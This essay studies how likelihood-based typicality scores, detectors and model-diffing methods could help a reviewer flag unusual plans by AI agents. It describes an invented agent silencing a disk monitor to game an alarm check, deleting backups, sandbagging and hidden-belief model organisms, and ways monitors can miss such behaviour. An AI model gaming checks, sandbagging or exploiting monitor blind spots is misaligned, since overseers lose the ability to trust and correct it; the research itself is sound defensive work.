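In the default version, *p* is Falcon-7B, an open base model, and *q* is the same model after instruction tuning. The index *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. The numerator is the passage's surprisal under *q*, which per token is the log of its perplexity. The denominator is the surprisal *q* would assign, on average, to tokens drawn from *p* at the same positions. Per token, it is the log of what Hans and colleagues call cross-perplexity. If *p* and *q* were the same model, the denominator would be the entropy.

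The capybara passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a Binoculars score of 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. The subject made high surprisal likely for any author, but GPT-4's words were 27 percent less surprising than the cross-perplexity baseline. The score was below the Binoculars threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified the passage as machine-written. Its DetectGPT score was 0.14, just under that detector's threshold of 0.17, so DetectGPT misclassified it as human.

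On three collections of news, stories and student essays, Binoculars detected more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging about one human text in 10,000. Such a low false-positive rate matters when machine-written text is rare. Changes of style had little effect on its accuracy. For example, asking a model to write like a pirate raised the rate of missed texts by only one percentage point. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT remain standard baselines, and *SPADE* (2026) ran each with three pairs of models, including the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

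Like the typicality score, Binoculars is unreliable on memorized text. The US Constitution scored 0.76, well inside the machine range, and 3 of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested fell on the machine side of the threshold. An agent's plan copied from a well-known manual could also score in the machine range, whether or not its procedure suited the task.

### Errors by domain, language, generator and length

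More recent comparisons show how much these scores vary with the material. In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) tested nine detectors on RAID, a benchmark with texts in eight domains from 11 generators. Their own method shuffles the sentences within each paragraph and measures how the perplexity changes. Shuffling keeps the subject and nearly the same words, so the comparison isolates the effect of sentence order, which they expected to be larger for machine text. The method uses several measures of the change. Each one counts as a vote for human or machine, depending on which kind of text from the same domain more often produces that value, and the majority determines the label.

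The table lists the average error rates over the eight domains for each detector discussed here, and the domain where it missed the most machine text.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed | Most missed in one domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminol-AIDetect | 0.1% | 3.1% | 15.3% (abstracts) |
| Binoculars | 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.7% (Reddit) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.7% | 4.4% | 13.4% (poetry) |
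| LRR | 4.3% | 8.4% | 14.0% (abstracts) |
| Log-rank | 4.6% | 4.7% | 8.6% (poetry) |
| Log-likelihood | 4.8% | 5.0% | 10.8% (poetry) |
| Entropy | 18.2% | 17.0% | 23.2% (Wikipedia) |
| Rank | 20.8% | 12.4% | 17.9% (recipes) |

The comparison is slightly uneven. La Cava and Tagarelli call their method zero-shot, meaning it needs no training examples, but they fitted its distributions to labelled texts from each domain. They also passed the older scores through a logistic regression, a simple trained classifier. The detectors also differ in how they balance false positives against false negatives.

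The results by domain support correcting for context. Log-likelihood flagged 11.9 percent of human poems as machine-written but only 1.8 percent of human book passages, while Binoculars flagged 0.3 percent of each. A reviewer who used one raw likelihood threshold for every kind of task could expect false-positive rates to vary similarly, since a threshold that suits database maintenance may be far off for travel bookings.

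Changing the language caused much larger errors. On news articles in 18 languages, Binoculars missed 0.3 percent of machine texts in English, 76 percent in German and all of them in Russian. Its average miss rate was 82 percent, compared with 58 percent for Fast-DetectGPT and 9 percent for Luminol-AIDetect, which still missed half of the Slovenian texts. La Cava and Tagarelli blame tokenizers that break these languages into small fragments and make probability estimates less stable. Hans and colleagues had earlier blamed the Falcon models' weak command of some languages. Almost none of the errors were human texts labeled as machine-written, because when a model is weak in a language, all text in that language looks too surprising to be machine-written. A reviewer that flags surprising text could therefore flag ordinary plans in Russian or Slovenian.

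A related worry is that detectors may mistake the work of people writing in a second language for machine text. Hans and colleagues cite a finding that commercial detectors marked between 48 and 76 percent of English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Their own detector correctly classified 99.67 percent of such essays, and correcting the grammar did not change its accuracy. The two results come from different collections of essays, so they are not directly comparable, but they show that this bias is not inevitable.

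How well likelihood detects machine-written text depends on the generator, even when the detector uses the generator's own probabilities. Su and colleagues found that log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.91 on Wikipedia-style paragraphs by GPT-2, but 0.43 on those by a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Llama's paragraphs were, if anything, less probable under Llama than the human ones, possibly because Llama had memorized parts of Wikipedia. LRR had an AUROC of 0.69 on the same texts, which is better but still poor.

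Trained classifiers have a different problem with new generators, because they learn patterns specific to the systems in their training data. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025) addresses this with a weighted average of a trained classifier, a DetectGPT-style score and a set of stylistic features. In the best mixture, the classifier had a weight of 0.55 and the DetectGPT-style score about 0.30. The reported accuracy was 94.2 percent on a test that included unfamiliar generators.

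Short texts are difficult for all of these methods because an average over a few tokens is noisy. On stories by ChatGPT and GPT-4, Fast-DetectGPT became steadily more accurate as passages grew longer, but DetectGPT got worse on GPT-4's stories beyond about 90 words. La Cava and Tagarelli describe extremely short texts as an open challenge for every existing approach, which suggests that single steps of a plan would also be hard to score.

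Paraphrasing weakens likelihood-based detectors too, because it changes a text's score while leaving the content much the same.

### Text that is only partly machine-written

An agent's plan may contain one strange step among many ordinary ones, and detectors face a similar situation when a machine has written only part of a text. *C-HAT-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) started from 5,000 human texts in Chinese, covering news, law, questions and answers, encyclopedia entries and literature. Six models produced more than 240,000 variants by continuing a short human opening, replacing part of the text, rewriting all of it, or writing a new text from a prompt with varying detail about the original.

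The table gives the AUROC for selected detectors and conditions. SpecDetect, a newer detector that needs no training, had the best results in its group.

| Detector | Continuation | 15–35% replaced, scattered | 50–75% replaced, one block | Deep rewriting | Prompt with task only | Prompt with content and constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
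| Log-rank | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Entropy | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| LRR | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Binoculars | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| SpecDetect | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Across 17 detectors, including seven trained classifiers, the average AUROC was 12 percent lower on the collaborative texts than on continuations. Binoculars did especially badly on texts with small, scattered replacements, where its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.58, below that of plain log-likelihood. Yang and colleagues averaged scores over 512-token windows, so human sentences diluted the signal from machine ones.

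A machine wrote all of the prompted texts, but they became harder to detect as the prompt supplied more of the original's content. The AUROC for Binoculars was 0.87 when the prompt gave only the task, 0.79 when it added the key content, and 0.75 when it also added the conventions of the domain. The scores may depend on who chose the content as well as who chose the words. The capybara problem could also explain the drop, because the detectors never saw the prompts, and specific details are hard to predict without them. If so, dividing by cross-perplexity corrects for only part of that difficulty.

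Fast-DetectGPT did worse than plain log-likelihood in every column, although it had done clearly better on English texts. Its correction relies on the model's estimate of how surprising other tokens would have been. When the model fits the material badly, that estimate can add more error than it removes.

### A baseline for the agent's task

A raw likelihood score depends on both how unusual a plan is and how predictable any plan for that task would be. Suppose a reviewer has two plans of 200 tokens each, with the invented figures below.

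| Plan | Mean surprisal (bits) | Expected surprisal (bits) | Standard deviations from expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a web server by an odd route | 2.0 | 1.2 | 7.5 above |
| Reconcile two sets of customer records | 4.1 | 4.2 | 0.9 below |

The last column assumes that the surprisal of each token has a standard deviation of 1.5 bits. The second plan has twice the raw surprisal of the first, but it is full of names and amounts that nobody could predict. The first plan restarts a web server, which is routine, so 2 bits per token is far more than the task explains. The corrected score correctly ranks the first plan as stranger, unlike the raw score.

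Unlike most detectors, the reviewer has the prompt. Scoring the plan with the task description as context removes much of the capybara problem, but not all of it, because tasks still differ in how many reasonable solutions they allow and how much unpredictable detail those solutions contain.

A correction can also remove too much. Altered copies of a plan still contain its strange idea, as with the disk monitor, so comparing the plan with them can hide the strangeness. Entropy measured along the text avoids this problem at the point of decision, but the commands that follow are easy to predict once the decision is made, and they move the average back towards normal.

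Most of this evidence also comes from prose. Hans and colleagues did not test source code, but much of an agent's output is code and commands, which have few natural paraphrases and many exact strings such as file names. A threshold derived from news articles has no clear meaning for such output. The choice of baseline model also matters, since Binoculars worked best with two closely related models. For a trained agent, the base model it was trained from is already a closely related model.

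## Choosing the reference model

The surprisal of the plan "Turn off the disk monitor" depends on which model scores it. A reviewer can use the agent's own base model, a base model from another developer, a model tuned to follow instructions, or a model trained on records of people doing the same work, and a low probability means something different in each case.

### What "unlikely" means under each model

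If the agent's own base model scores a plan as unlikely, the agent would rarely have written that plan before its later training. The agent and its base model divide text into the same tokens and learned from the same pretraining data, so any difference between their scores comes from the later training. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) relied on this to investigate why instruction-tuned models give less complete answers when they have to avoid, for example, commas. It used the base models to test whether complete answers under such constraints are simply improbable text. The base models gave these answers a perplexity only 1.15 times that of ordinary answers for Llama and 1.51 times for Mistral. The paper therefore attributes the less complete answers to instruction tuning, although it compared only 20 pairs of answers per model. The main obstacle to using the agent's own base model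 is that many developers never release it.

Another developer's base model gives the reviewer a second check on a plan, by scoring how typical it is of the text that developer collected. But a low score may only reflect missing knowledge. For example, a model whose data ends in 2023 will assign a low probability to the name of a tool released in 2025. The other developer's model probably also uses different tokens, so the reviewer should compare bits for the whole plan, or bits per character, instead of perplexities.

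An instruction-tuned model assigns low likelihood to plans that a helpful assistant would not write. Human administrators take shortcuts and leave terse notes that no assistant would produce, so using this model as the reference can flag normal human behaviour as atypical. It can also pass plans that only an assistant would write.

A model trained on tickets and command histories from real administrators is the closest fit for the safety question, because it assigns low likelihood to plans that administrators seldom carry out. However, a company's records are few compared with web text, and they cover routine work better than emergencies. They also include the staff's bad habits. If agents already do some of the work, the reviewer has to remove their actions from the records before training.

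### How preference training affects prediction

Preference training seems to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared two open base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. They measured perplexity on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, news and conversations with assistants. The RLHF versions did consistently worse, even on the conversations, which most resemble what they produce.

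Li and colleagues then trained both versions further on each collection, and the RLHF versions still did worse. A reviewer who wants a model of administrators' records should therefore probably start from a base model rather than a chat model.

These models are now old, and newer measurements are less direct. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026), 28 models continued professional short stories one sentence at a time. Each model then scored its own sentence and the one the author had written. The table gives the median ratio of the surprisal of the author's sentence to that of the model's sentence for stories from *The New Yorker*.

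| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.12 | 2.07 |

The ratio rose sharply for some models and hardly changed for others, so the effect depends on how the developer trained the model. Sui's ratios do not show whether a rise came from human text becoming harder to predict, as Li and colleagues found, or from the model's own text becoming easier to predict.

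Sui also had a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, score the sentences from four of the instruction-tuned models. The ratio fell to between 1.02 and 1.16. Much of the original gap therefore arose because each model assigns high probability to its own output. An agent is a poor reference for its own plans for the same reason: it will score nearly all of them as typical.

A reviewer cares about choices as well as wording, and the evidence on choices is more recent and more direct. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested how well 120 pairs of base and aligned models predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. "Aligned" here means any model with post-training, usually instruction tuning followed by preference training. The researchers gave each model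 the rules and history of the game, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject", with what the person did.

The base model's predictions correlated better with human choices in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The advantage shrank to about five to one when both models received the same prompt. It persisted when the prompt described the player as expert, selfish or emotional.

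The result reversed for simpler decisions. Aligned models won about four to one on single-round games and about two to one on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of longer games, before the players had any history with each other. Shapira and colleagues suggest that aligned models predict what people ought to do, which is a good guess for a simple choice but misses the retaliation and bargaining that develop over many rounds.

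An agent's work also builds up a history, which is a reason to use a base model as the reference. But the players in these games chose among two or three options, and an administrator has far more. The counts also show only which model in each pair predicted better, and even that model may have predicted poorly.

### Machine-written text in pretraining data

The case for base models depends on their having learned from human writing, which is only partly true of recent ones. Developers collect some machine-written text by accident when they gather pretraining data from the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. They estimate that about 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022.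 The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 over the previous two years.

The estimate combines two detectors, one of them Binoculars, and corrects for their errors using labelled texts and pages from before 2022. It does not give the share of machine text in any model's training data, because a page counts even if a model only edited it, and developers filter the crawl before they use it. The share also depends on which sites are included. It was 11.6 percent on the most widely linked sites, such as those of Wikimedia and large institutions, and 27.5 percent on the least linked.

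Developers also add machine-written text on purpose, in much larger quantities. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion, so if all the synthetic data went into that mix, it made up about 40 percent. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were web text that a model had rephrased. Rephrasing keeps much of the original content but replaces the human wording, so it probably distorts a base model's likelihoods more as a measure of typical style than as a measure of typical ideas.

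Other synthetic data also affects ideas. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports pretraining on tasks and solutions that models generated from scratch. *Motif 3* (2026) reports pretraining on synthetic question-answer pairs, alongside data collected as late as March 2026. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is more worrying for a reviewer of agents, because its pipeline generates synthetic reasoning and agentic data, and the later stages of pretraining also include instruction-style examples. A base model trained on many agents' solutions may assign an ordinary probability to a plan that is common among agents but not among people.

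Some evidence also suggests that base models still write more like people than their tuned versions do. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found that commercial detectors often classified text from base models as human, but not text from their instruction-tuned counterparts. The detectors may only be responding to the style of an assistant, so this is weak evidence that base models make human choices.

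A base model trained on web text from before 2022 avoids most contamination from machine-written text, but its training data doesn't cover newer tools and procedures. A reviewer could score plans with both an older and a newer base model. If a plan is unlikely only under the older model and contains no new names or commands, the newer model may assign it a higher likelihood because of machine-written text in its training data.

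### Why the lowest perplexity is not the best guide

It is tempting to choose whichever model has the lowest perplexity, since pretraining lowers perplexity by bringing a model closer to its training text. One problem is that perplexity combines two properties, how often a model's best guess is right and how confident it is. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a simple case in which a model chooses between two options, is right with frequency *a*, and always gives its choice the probability *c*. Its mean surprisal is:

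$$-a\log_2 c-(1-a)\log_2(1-c)$$

Suppose one model is right 80 percent of the time and gives its choice a probability of 80 percent, while a second is right 88 percent of the time but gives its choice a probability of 99 percent. The first has a mean surprisal of 0.72 bits and the second 0.81 bits, because each of the second model's confident mistakes has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. The first model therefore has lower perplexity, although the second is more accurate. Preferring the first model may be reasonable for a typicality score, because the reviewer uses the probabilities themselves and the second model's are misleading.

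Another of their results is harder to dismiss. They prove that if a common type of language model can copy some arbitrarily long bit string correctly and with near certainty, it must copy another long string wrongly with a mean surprisal close to zero. For example, they compared a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, their perplexities converged, while the probability of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed. They observed this trend in a small model trained for the task and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B. A model can therefore have a low mean surprisal on a long plan and still be wrong about the one step that matters.

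Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. If the reviewer uses agents' plans, the model with the lowest perplexity will be the agent itself or one trained on similar outputs, and it will flag very little. Using well-known manuals may instead favor a model that has memorized them.

The reviewer needs a model that separates strange plans from ordinary human ones. Suppose model A gives human plans an average of 1.5 bits per token and deliberately strange plans 1.6, while model B gives them 2.0 and 2.8. If scores vary equally under both, model B is the better reference despite its higher perplexity on human plans. For a fair comparison, the reviewer should use human plans that could not have been in either model's training data.

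### What the model reads before the plan

The reference model also needs some context before it scores the plan, and the context can change the score more than the choice of model does. In Sui's test with the separate scoring model, including the preceding story lowered the surprisal of human authors' sentences in *The New Yorker* by a median of 1.9 bits per token, and that of machine-written sentences by 2.5 to 2.8 bits.

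The context for an agent's plan could be the task alone, the task and the agent's system prompt (its deployer's standing instructions), or both plus the private reasoning the agent wrote before acting. Suppose an agent told to free space on a full server turns off the disk monitor. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the surprisal of that choice might change. Each row adds to the context of the row above.

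| Added context | Probability of turning off the monitor | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Task: "Free space on the full server." | 1/500 | 9.0 |
| System prompt: "Users must not see any alarms tonight." | 1/30 | 4.9 |
| Private reasoning: "The check only looks for an alarm, so I can silence it." | 9/10 | 0.15 |

When the reference model is given only the task, the agent's choice looks strange. Adding the system prompt makes the choice less surprising, and part of that drop is legitimate because the prompt supplies a reason that a human administrator would also have known. Adding the agent's private reasoning makes the action almost certain, so the score then shows only that the agent did what it had just decided to do.

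The private reasoning hides the strange idea only if the reviewer doesn't score the reasoning too. Surprisals add, so if the reasoning above has a surprisal of 40 bits given the task and the system prompt, the reasoning and the action together have a surprisal of 40.15 bits. That total includes the surprisal of both the decision and the reasoning's wording, so the decision is harder to detect.

Li and colleagues found that when RLHF models continued their own text, they gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the figure was well below 0.7 on both human text and their own. The study did not cover private reasoning or measure how a base model scores an agent's text. But it suggests that an agent's earlier words largely determine its later ones, so a reference model given those earlier words may predict the rest easily.

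For the safety question, the context should match what a person in the agent's position would have known. That includes the task, the permissions and any facts in the system prompt, but not the agent's own reasoning. A second score, computed with the reasoning added to the context, can show where the unusual decision arose. If the action is unlikely without the reasoning but likely with it, the reviewer should read the reasoning.

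The reviewer can also measure how much the task helps predict a plan. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) describes instruction-following difficulty, a measure based on the ratio of a response's perplexity with the instruction to its perplexity without it. If the task lowers a plan's perplexity from 8 to 4, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 1 means the task barely made the plan more predictable, and the plan may serve some other purpose or consist of generic phrases.

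The format of the context also matters, because a base model only continues text. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, base models gave very little probability to any valid choice when the prompt was in plain conversational language. They needed a structured prompt that ended with a partly completed field for the decision. A reviewer might similarly present the task as a support ticket followed by an administrator's work log.

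### Comparing the agent with an earlier version

A single reference model cannot show whether training made a plan more likely. Scoring the same text with two models can. Researchers developed this comparison into an auditing method in 2026, under the name perplexity differencing. It looks for behaviour that fine-tuning has added to a model, and it works as follows:

1. Take about 10,000 openings of three tokens each from general collections of web text or code.
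2. Have the fine-tuned model continue each opening for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token.
3. Compute the perplexity of each completion under the fine-tuned model and under a reference model, usually the version before fine-tuning.
4. Rank the completions by the gap between the two perplexities and read those at the top, which are likely under the fine-tuned model and unlikely under the reference.

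The researchers tried it on 76 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unwanted behaviour. They ranged from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and their behaviours included false beliefs, insecure code and responses to secret triggers. For the vast majority of these models, the top completions revealed the behaviour, even though the openings were unrelated to it. Models trained on a narrow set of harmful examples also produced harmful completions on other subjects, and these ranked near the top, so the top completions were not all just memorized training sentences.

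The researchers also tested the method on AuditBench, a benchmark in which an AI agent investigates models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Given the top-ranked completions, the agent had an average detection rate of 0.73, higher than with any tool previously tested on the benchmark. The result mostly held with a reference model from another family, OLMo 3 7B Instruct, so an outside auditor may be able to use the method without the earlier version of the model being audited.

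It failed on models trained by the UK's AI Security Institute to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on certain tasks. In one case, the top completions revealed only a decoy trait, the overuse of double negatives. It also largely failed on a model trained to assume that its user is female. None of the top 100 completions clearly showed the assumption, and only a few in the top 200 did.

Other methods have also missed that second behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of such a model with those of the original on 1,000 real user prompts. Neither of its two main methods found the gender assumption. A later check showed that the model had never expressed the assumption in those answers, so no comparison of them could have found it.

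The high detection rate may also overstate how well perplexity differencing would work on a more capable and strategically deceptive model. The method's developers concluded that many current model organisms leak their trained behaviour into unrelated text, and they expect that such a model probably would not.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the original without generating any text. The method runs both models on the same ordinary web text and, at each position, subtracts the original model's logits (the raw token scores that a model converts to probabilities) from the fine-tuned model's. It records the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most at each position, then lists those that appear most often across about 1,000 samples. Because it examines every token in the vocabulary, it can detect changes in the logits of tokens that the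 model would almost never choose.

Kocher and colleagues applied this to a Llama model with 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, which it had been trained to conceal. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The listed tokens included "chocolate" and related to at least a third of the beliefs. Other reference texts revealed more of them. With Spanish text, for example, the list included colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

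Such a list is harder to interpret than the completions from perplexity differencing, because the word "chocolate" alone doesn't show what the model has learned about chocolate. Diff Mining also currently requires both models to use the same tokens, which rules out most reference models from other families.

Both methods find what training changed, which may not be unusual for people. When perplexity differencing was used to compare Qwen3-4B-Instruct with its base version, many of the top completions had a Chinese legal or political framing, though plenty of people write that way. If training did not change the probability of an action that people would find very strange, the methods will miss it. The figures below are invented.

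| Output | Surprisal under the base model (bits) | Surprisal under the agent (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening with "Certainly, here is a plan" | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Turning off the disk monitor | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Deleting the backups | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Ranking by the gap puts the polite opening first and deleting the backups last, while ranking by surprisal under the base model reverses that order. At a surprisal of 10 bits, the agent would delete the backups in about 100 of every 100,000 plans, and a reviewer who looked only at the gap would have no reason to read any of them.

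## Scoring plans and actions

Typicality scores are easiest to interpret in board games. The rules fix the list of legal moves, so a model trained on human games can give each one a probability. A move's surprisal also isn't raised by a choice between synonyms or by file names and passwords. Plans for a server lack these advantages, but games show what a low probability means when few other factors affect it.

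### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one at the board game Go. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, in a shape that players normally use closer to the edge. DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators initially thought the move was a mistake.

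In its account of the match, published the same month, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, a surprisal of 13.3 bits, and attributed the figure only to "our data". In a documentary about the match, transcribed by Coconote, a team member describes looking inside AlphaGo for the figure.

The figure probably came from AlphaGo's policy network, which gives every legal move a probability. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe the network in an earlier version of the program in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move, much as developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token. The network's first choice matched the human's move in 57 percent of positions outside its training data.

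AlphaGo used these probabilities to direct a search through possible continuations. At each point, the search follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers, an estimate of how often the move leads to a win and a bonus *u*:

$$u \propto \frac{P}{1+N}$$

*P* is the policy network's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with a *P* of 1 in 10,000 starts with a tiny bonus. If a second move had a *P* of 25 percent and the same estimated value, the search would try it about 2,500 times before their bonuses were equal. The 1 in 10,000 measures only the first move's likelihood. AlphaGo computed value separately, so it could still choose that move if its estimated value was high enough.

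Lee's move 78, in the fourth game of the same match, led to his only win. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* reports that this move also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, so a reviewer who saw only the two scores could not have told which move came from the machine.

Such moves may also be less rare as a group than the figure suggests. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. If nearly all of them had probabilities just under 1 in 10,000, people would play one of them on almost 2.5 percent of turns. That is an upper limit, and the true rate is probably much lower, but it can be far above 1 in 10,000.

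People still disagree about how good move 37 was. Hassabis calls it decisive because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. The main developer of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, is less impressed. In the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *what was so great about move 37*, he wrote that modern programs' evaluation of the game barely changes around that move, and that both players had other options about as good. His account is better evidence of the move's quality because it rests on analysis by stronger programs. People had to analyse the game to judge the move, because its probability could not show how good it was.

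He also reported that a recent KataGo network, which learned mainly by playing against itself, gives move 37 a probability of about 25 percent before any search. That is a surprisal of about 2 bits, compared with 13.3 bits under AlphaGo's estimate of human play. A reviewer who used the KataGo network as the reference model would have had no reason to look at the move.

KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a more suitable reference, a 2024 network that predicts the moves of human players of different ranks and periods. The period matters because people have learned from Go programs since 2016, and many opening patterns have become more or less popular. A move that surprised every professional in 2016 might be less surprising if a professional played it today.

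### Models of human chess moves

In chess, researchers have built a series of models to predict human moves. The first, Maia, adapts the design of AlphaZero but learns from human games instead of games against itself. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that Maia's versions, each trained on players of a different strength, matched between 46 and 52 percent of human moves. Stockfish and Leela, two engines built to win, matched no more than 46 percent at any skill level, so the strongest available engine is a poor model of a typical player.

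Maia's lowest accuracy came from using a version trained on strong club players to predict the moves of much weaker ones. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes how Maia's successor, Maia-2, handles this with a single model that takes the players' ratings as input, in 11 bands, and predicts how people at that level play, including their mistakes. A beginner's most probable move may lose a piece. A reviewer of server plans must similarly choose whose plans to use for comparison, since a plan that is typical of trainees may be very unusual for experienced administrators.

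*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) calls the most accurate current predictor of human chess moves. The paper compared Maia-3 with earlier models on 884,049 positions from fast online games. The test leaves out the first 10 moves of each game, which models can easily memorize, and moves made after a player ran short of time.

| Model | Human moves matched | Uses earlier positions or moves |
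|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | Yes |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | Yes |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | Yes |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | No |
| Maia, version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% | No |

Even with Maia-3, players chose a move other than the model's first choice 43 percent of the time, so departing from the most likely move is normal. Matching accuracy measures only how often players make the model's first choice, so it gives little evidence on whether people play a move with a predicted probability of 1 in 10,000 about that often.

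GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, did better than Maia-2, although only GPT-3.5 saw the earlier moves. This is encouraging for using language models to predict human actions, but chess is unusually well documented, and people publish far fewer records of server maintenance.

Predicting a particular person is harder. *Matilda* reports that further training Maia on one player's games raised its accuracy by 4 or 5 percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000, the general model was often better. A company that wants to model its few administrators could also have too little data, although a newer method for chess needs only about 20 games per player.

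### The probability of a plan and of its wording

In open text, the probability of a plan is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings:

$$P(\text{plan} \mid x) = \sum_{y \,\in\, \text{wordings}} P(y \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the task and *y* is a text that expresses the plan. This sum and the probability of a single text can rank plans in opposite orders. Suppose plan A has 1,000 equally likely wordings and plan B has only one, perhaps because it is a command that people copy from a manual.

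| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wordings | 1,000 | 1 |
| Probability of each wording | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Surprisal of the text | 39.9 bits | 36.5 bits |
| Probability of the plan | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Surprisal of the plan | 29.9 bits | 36.5 bits |

Suppose plan A is 100 times as likely as plan B, but any text that expresses A is only a tenth as likely as any text that expresses B. A reviewer who ranked the texts from highest to lowest surprisal would read plan A first, even though it is the more common plan.

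If each text expresses only one plan, its surprisal is exactly the surprisal of the plan plus the surprisal of the wording given the plan. For plan A, these are 29.9 and 10 bits. The surprisal of the wording grows with length. A plan of ten sentences, each with 1,000 equally likely wordings, can be written in 10³⁰ ways, which adds about 100 bits to the surprisal of every text that expresses it. Subtracting the entropy removes the average surprisal of the wording, but the wording's surprisal still varies from text to text, and this variation can hide a difference of a few bits between plans.

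A reviewer can compute part of the sum by having a model write many different paraphrases, scoring each one and adding up the probabilities. The total is a lower bound, because any missing wordings would only increase it. With 200 of plan A's wordings, the total is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, enough to show that plan A is more likely than plan B. This works less well for long plans, since even a million paraphrases would be a negligible fraction of 10³⁰ possible wordings.

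### Estimating a plan's probability by sampling

The reviewer can use sampling to estimate a plan's probability without listing every way to word it. The reviewer gives the base model the task many times, groups the resulting plans by meaning, and counts how many match the agent's plan. If 33 of 1,000 sampled plans involve turning off the disk monitor, the estimated probability of that plan is 3.3 percent.

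When no sample matches a plan, the count still gives an upper limit on the plan's probability. A plan with a probability of 0.3 percent would be absent from all 1,000 samples only about 5 percent of the time, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The 95 percent upper bound is therefore about 0.3 percent, and in general about 3 divided by the number of samples. For 1,000 samples, this bound corresponds to a surprisal of at least 8.4 bits.

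That limit is too coarse for very rare plans. To show that a plan is rarer than 1 in 10,000, a reviewer needs about 30,000 samples with no match. Lowering the limit to plan A's probability of 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion. Small counts are also unreliable. If the true probability of turning off the disk monitor is 1 in 500, the reviewer will find two matches in 1,000 samples on average, but will find none about 14 percent of the time.

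Grouping by meaning also requires judgement, since "delete logs older than 30 days" and "delete logs older than 60 days" could count as the same plan or as different ones. If the groups are very fine, almost every sample is unique and even an ordinary plan looks rare. Turning off the disk monitor, on the other hand, could look common if the groups are so broad that it counts as "dealing with the alarm". For a safety review, it makes sense to group plans by how they would affect the server and the people who depend on it.

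The person or model that groups the samples will make mistakes. If they wrongly count one unrelated sample in 200 as a match, a plan that the base model never produces will still have about five matches in 1,000 samples. The reviewer would then estimate its probability at 0.5 percent, which is higher than the true probability of turning off the monitor in the previous example. For rare plans, a person should therefore check every match.

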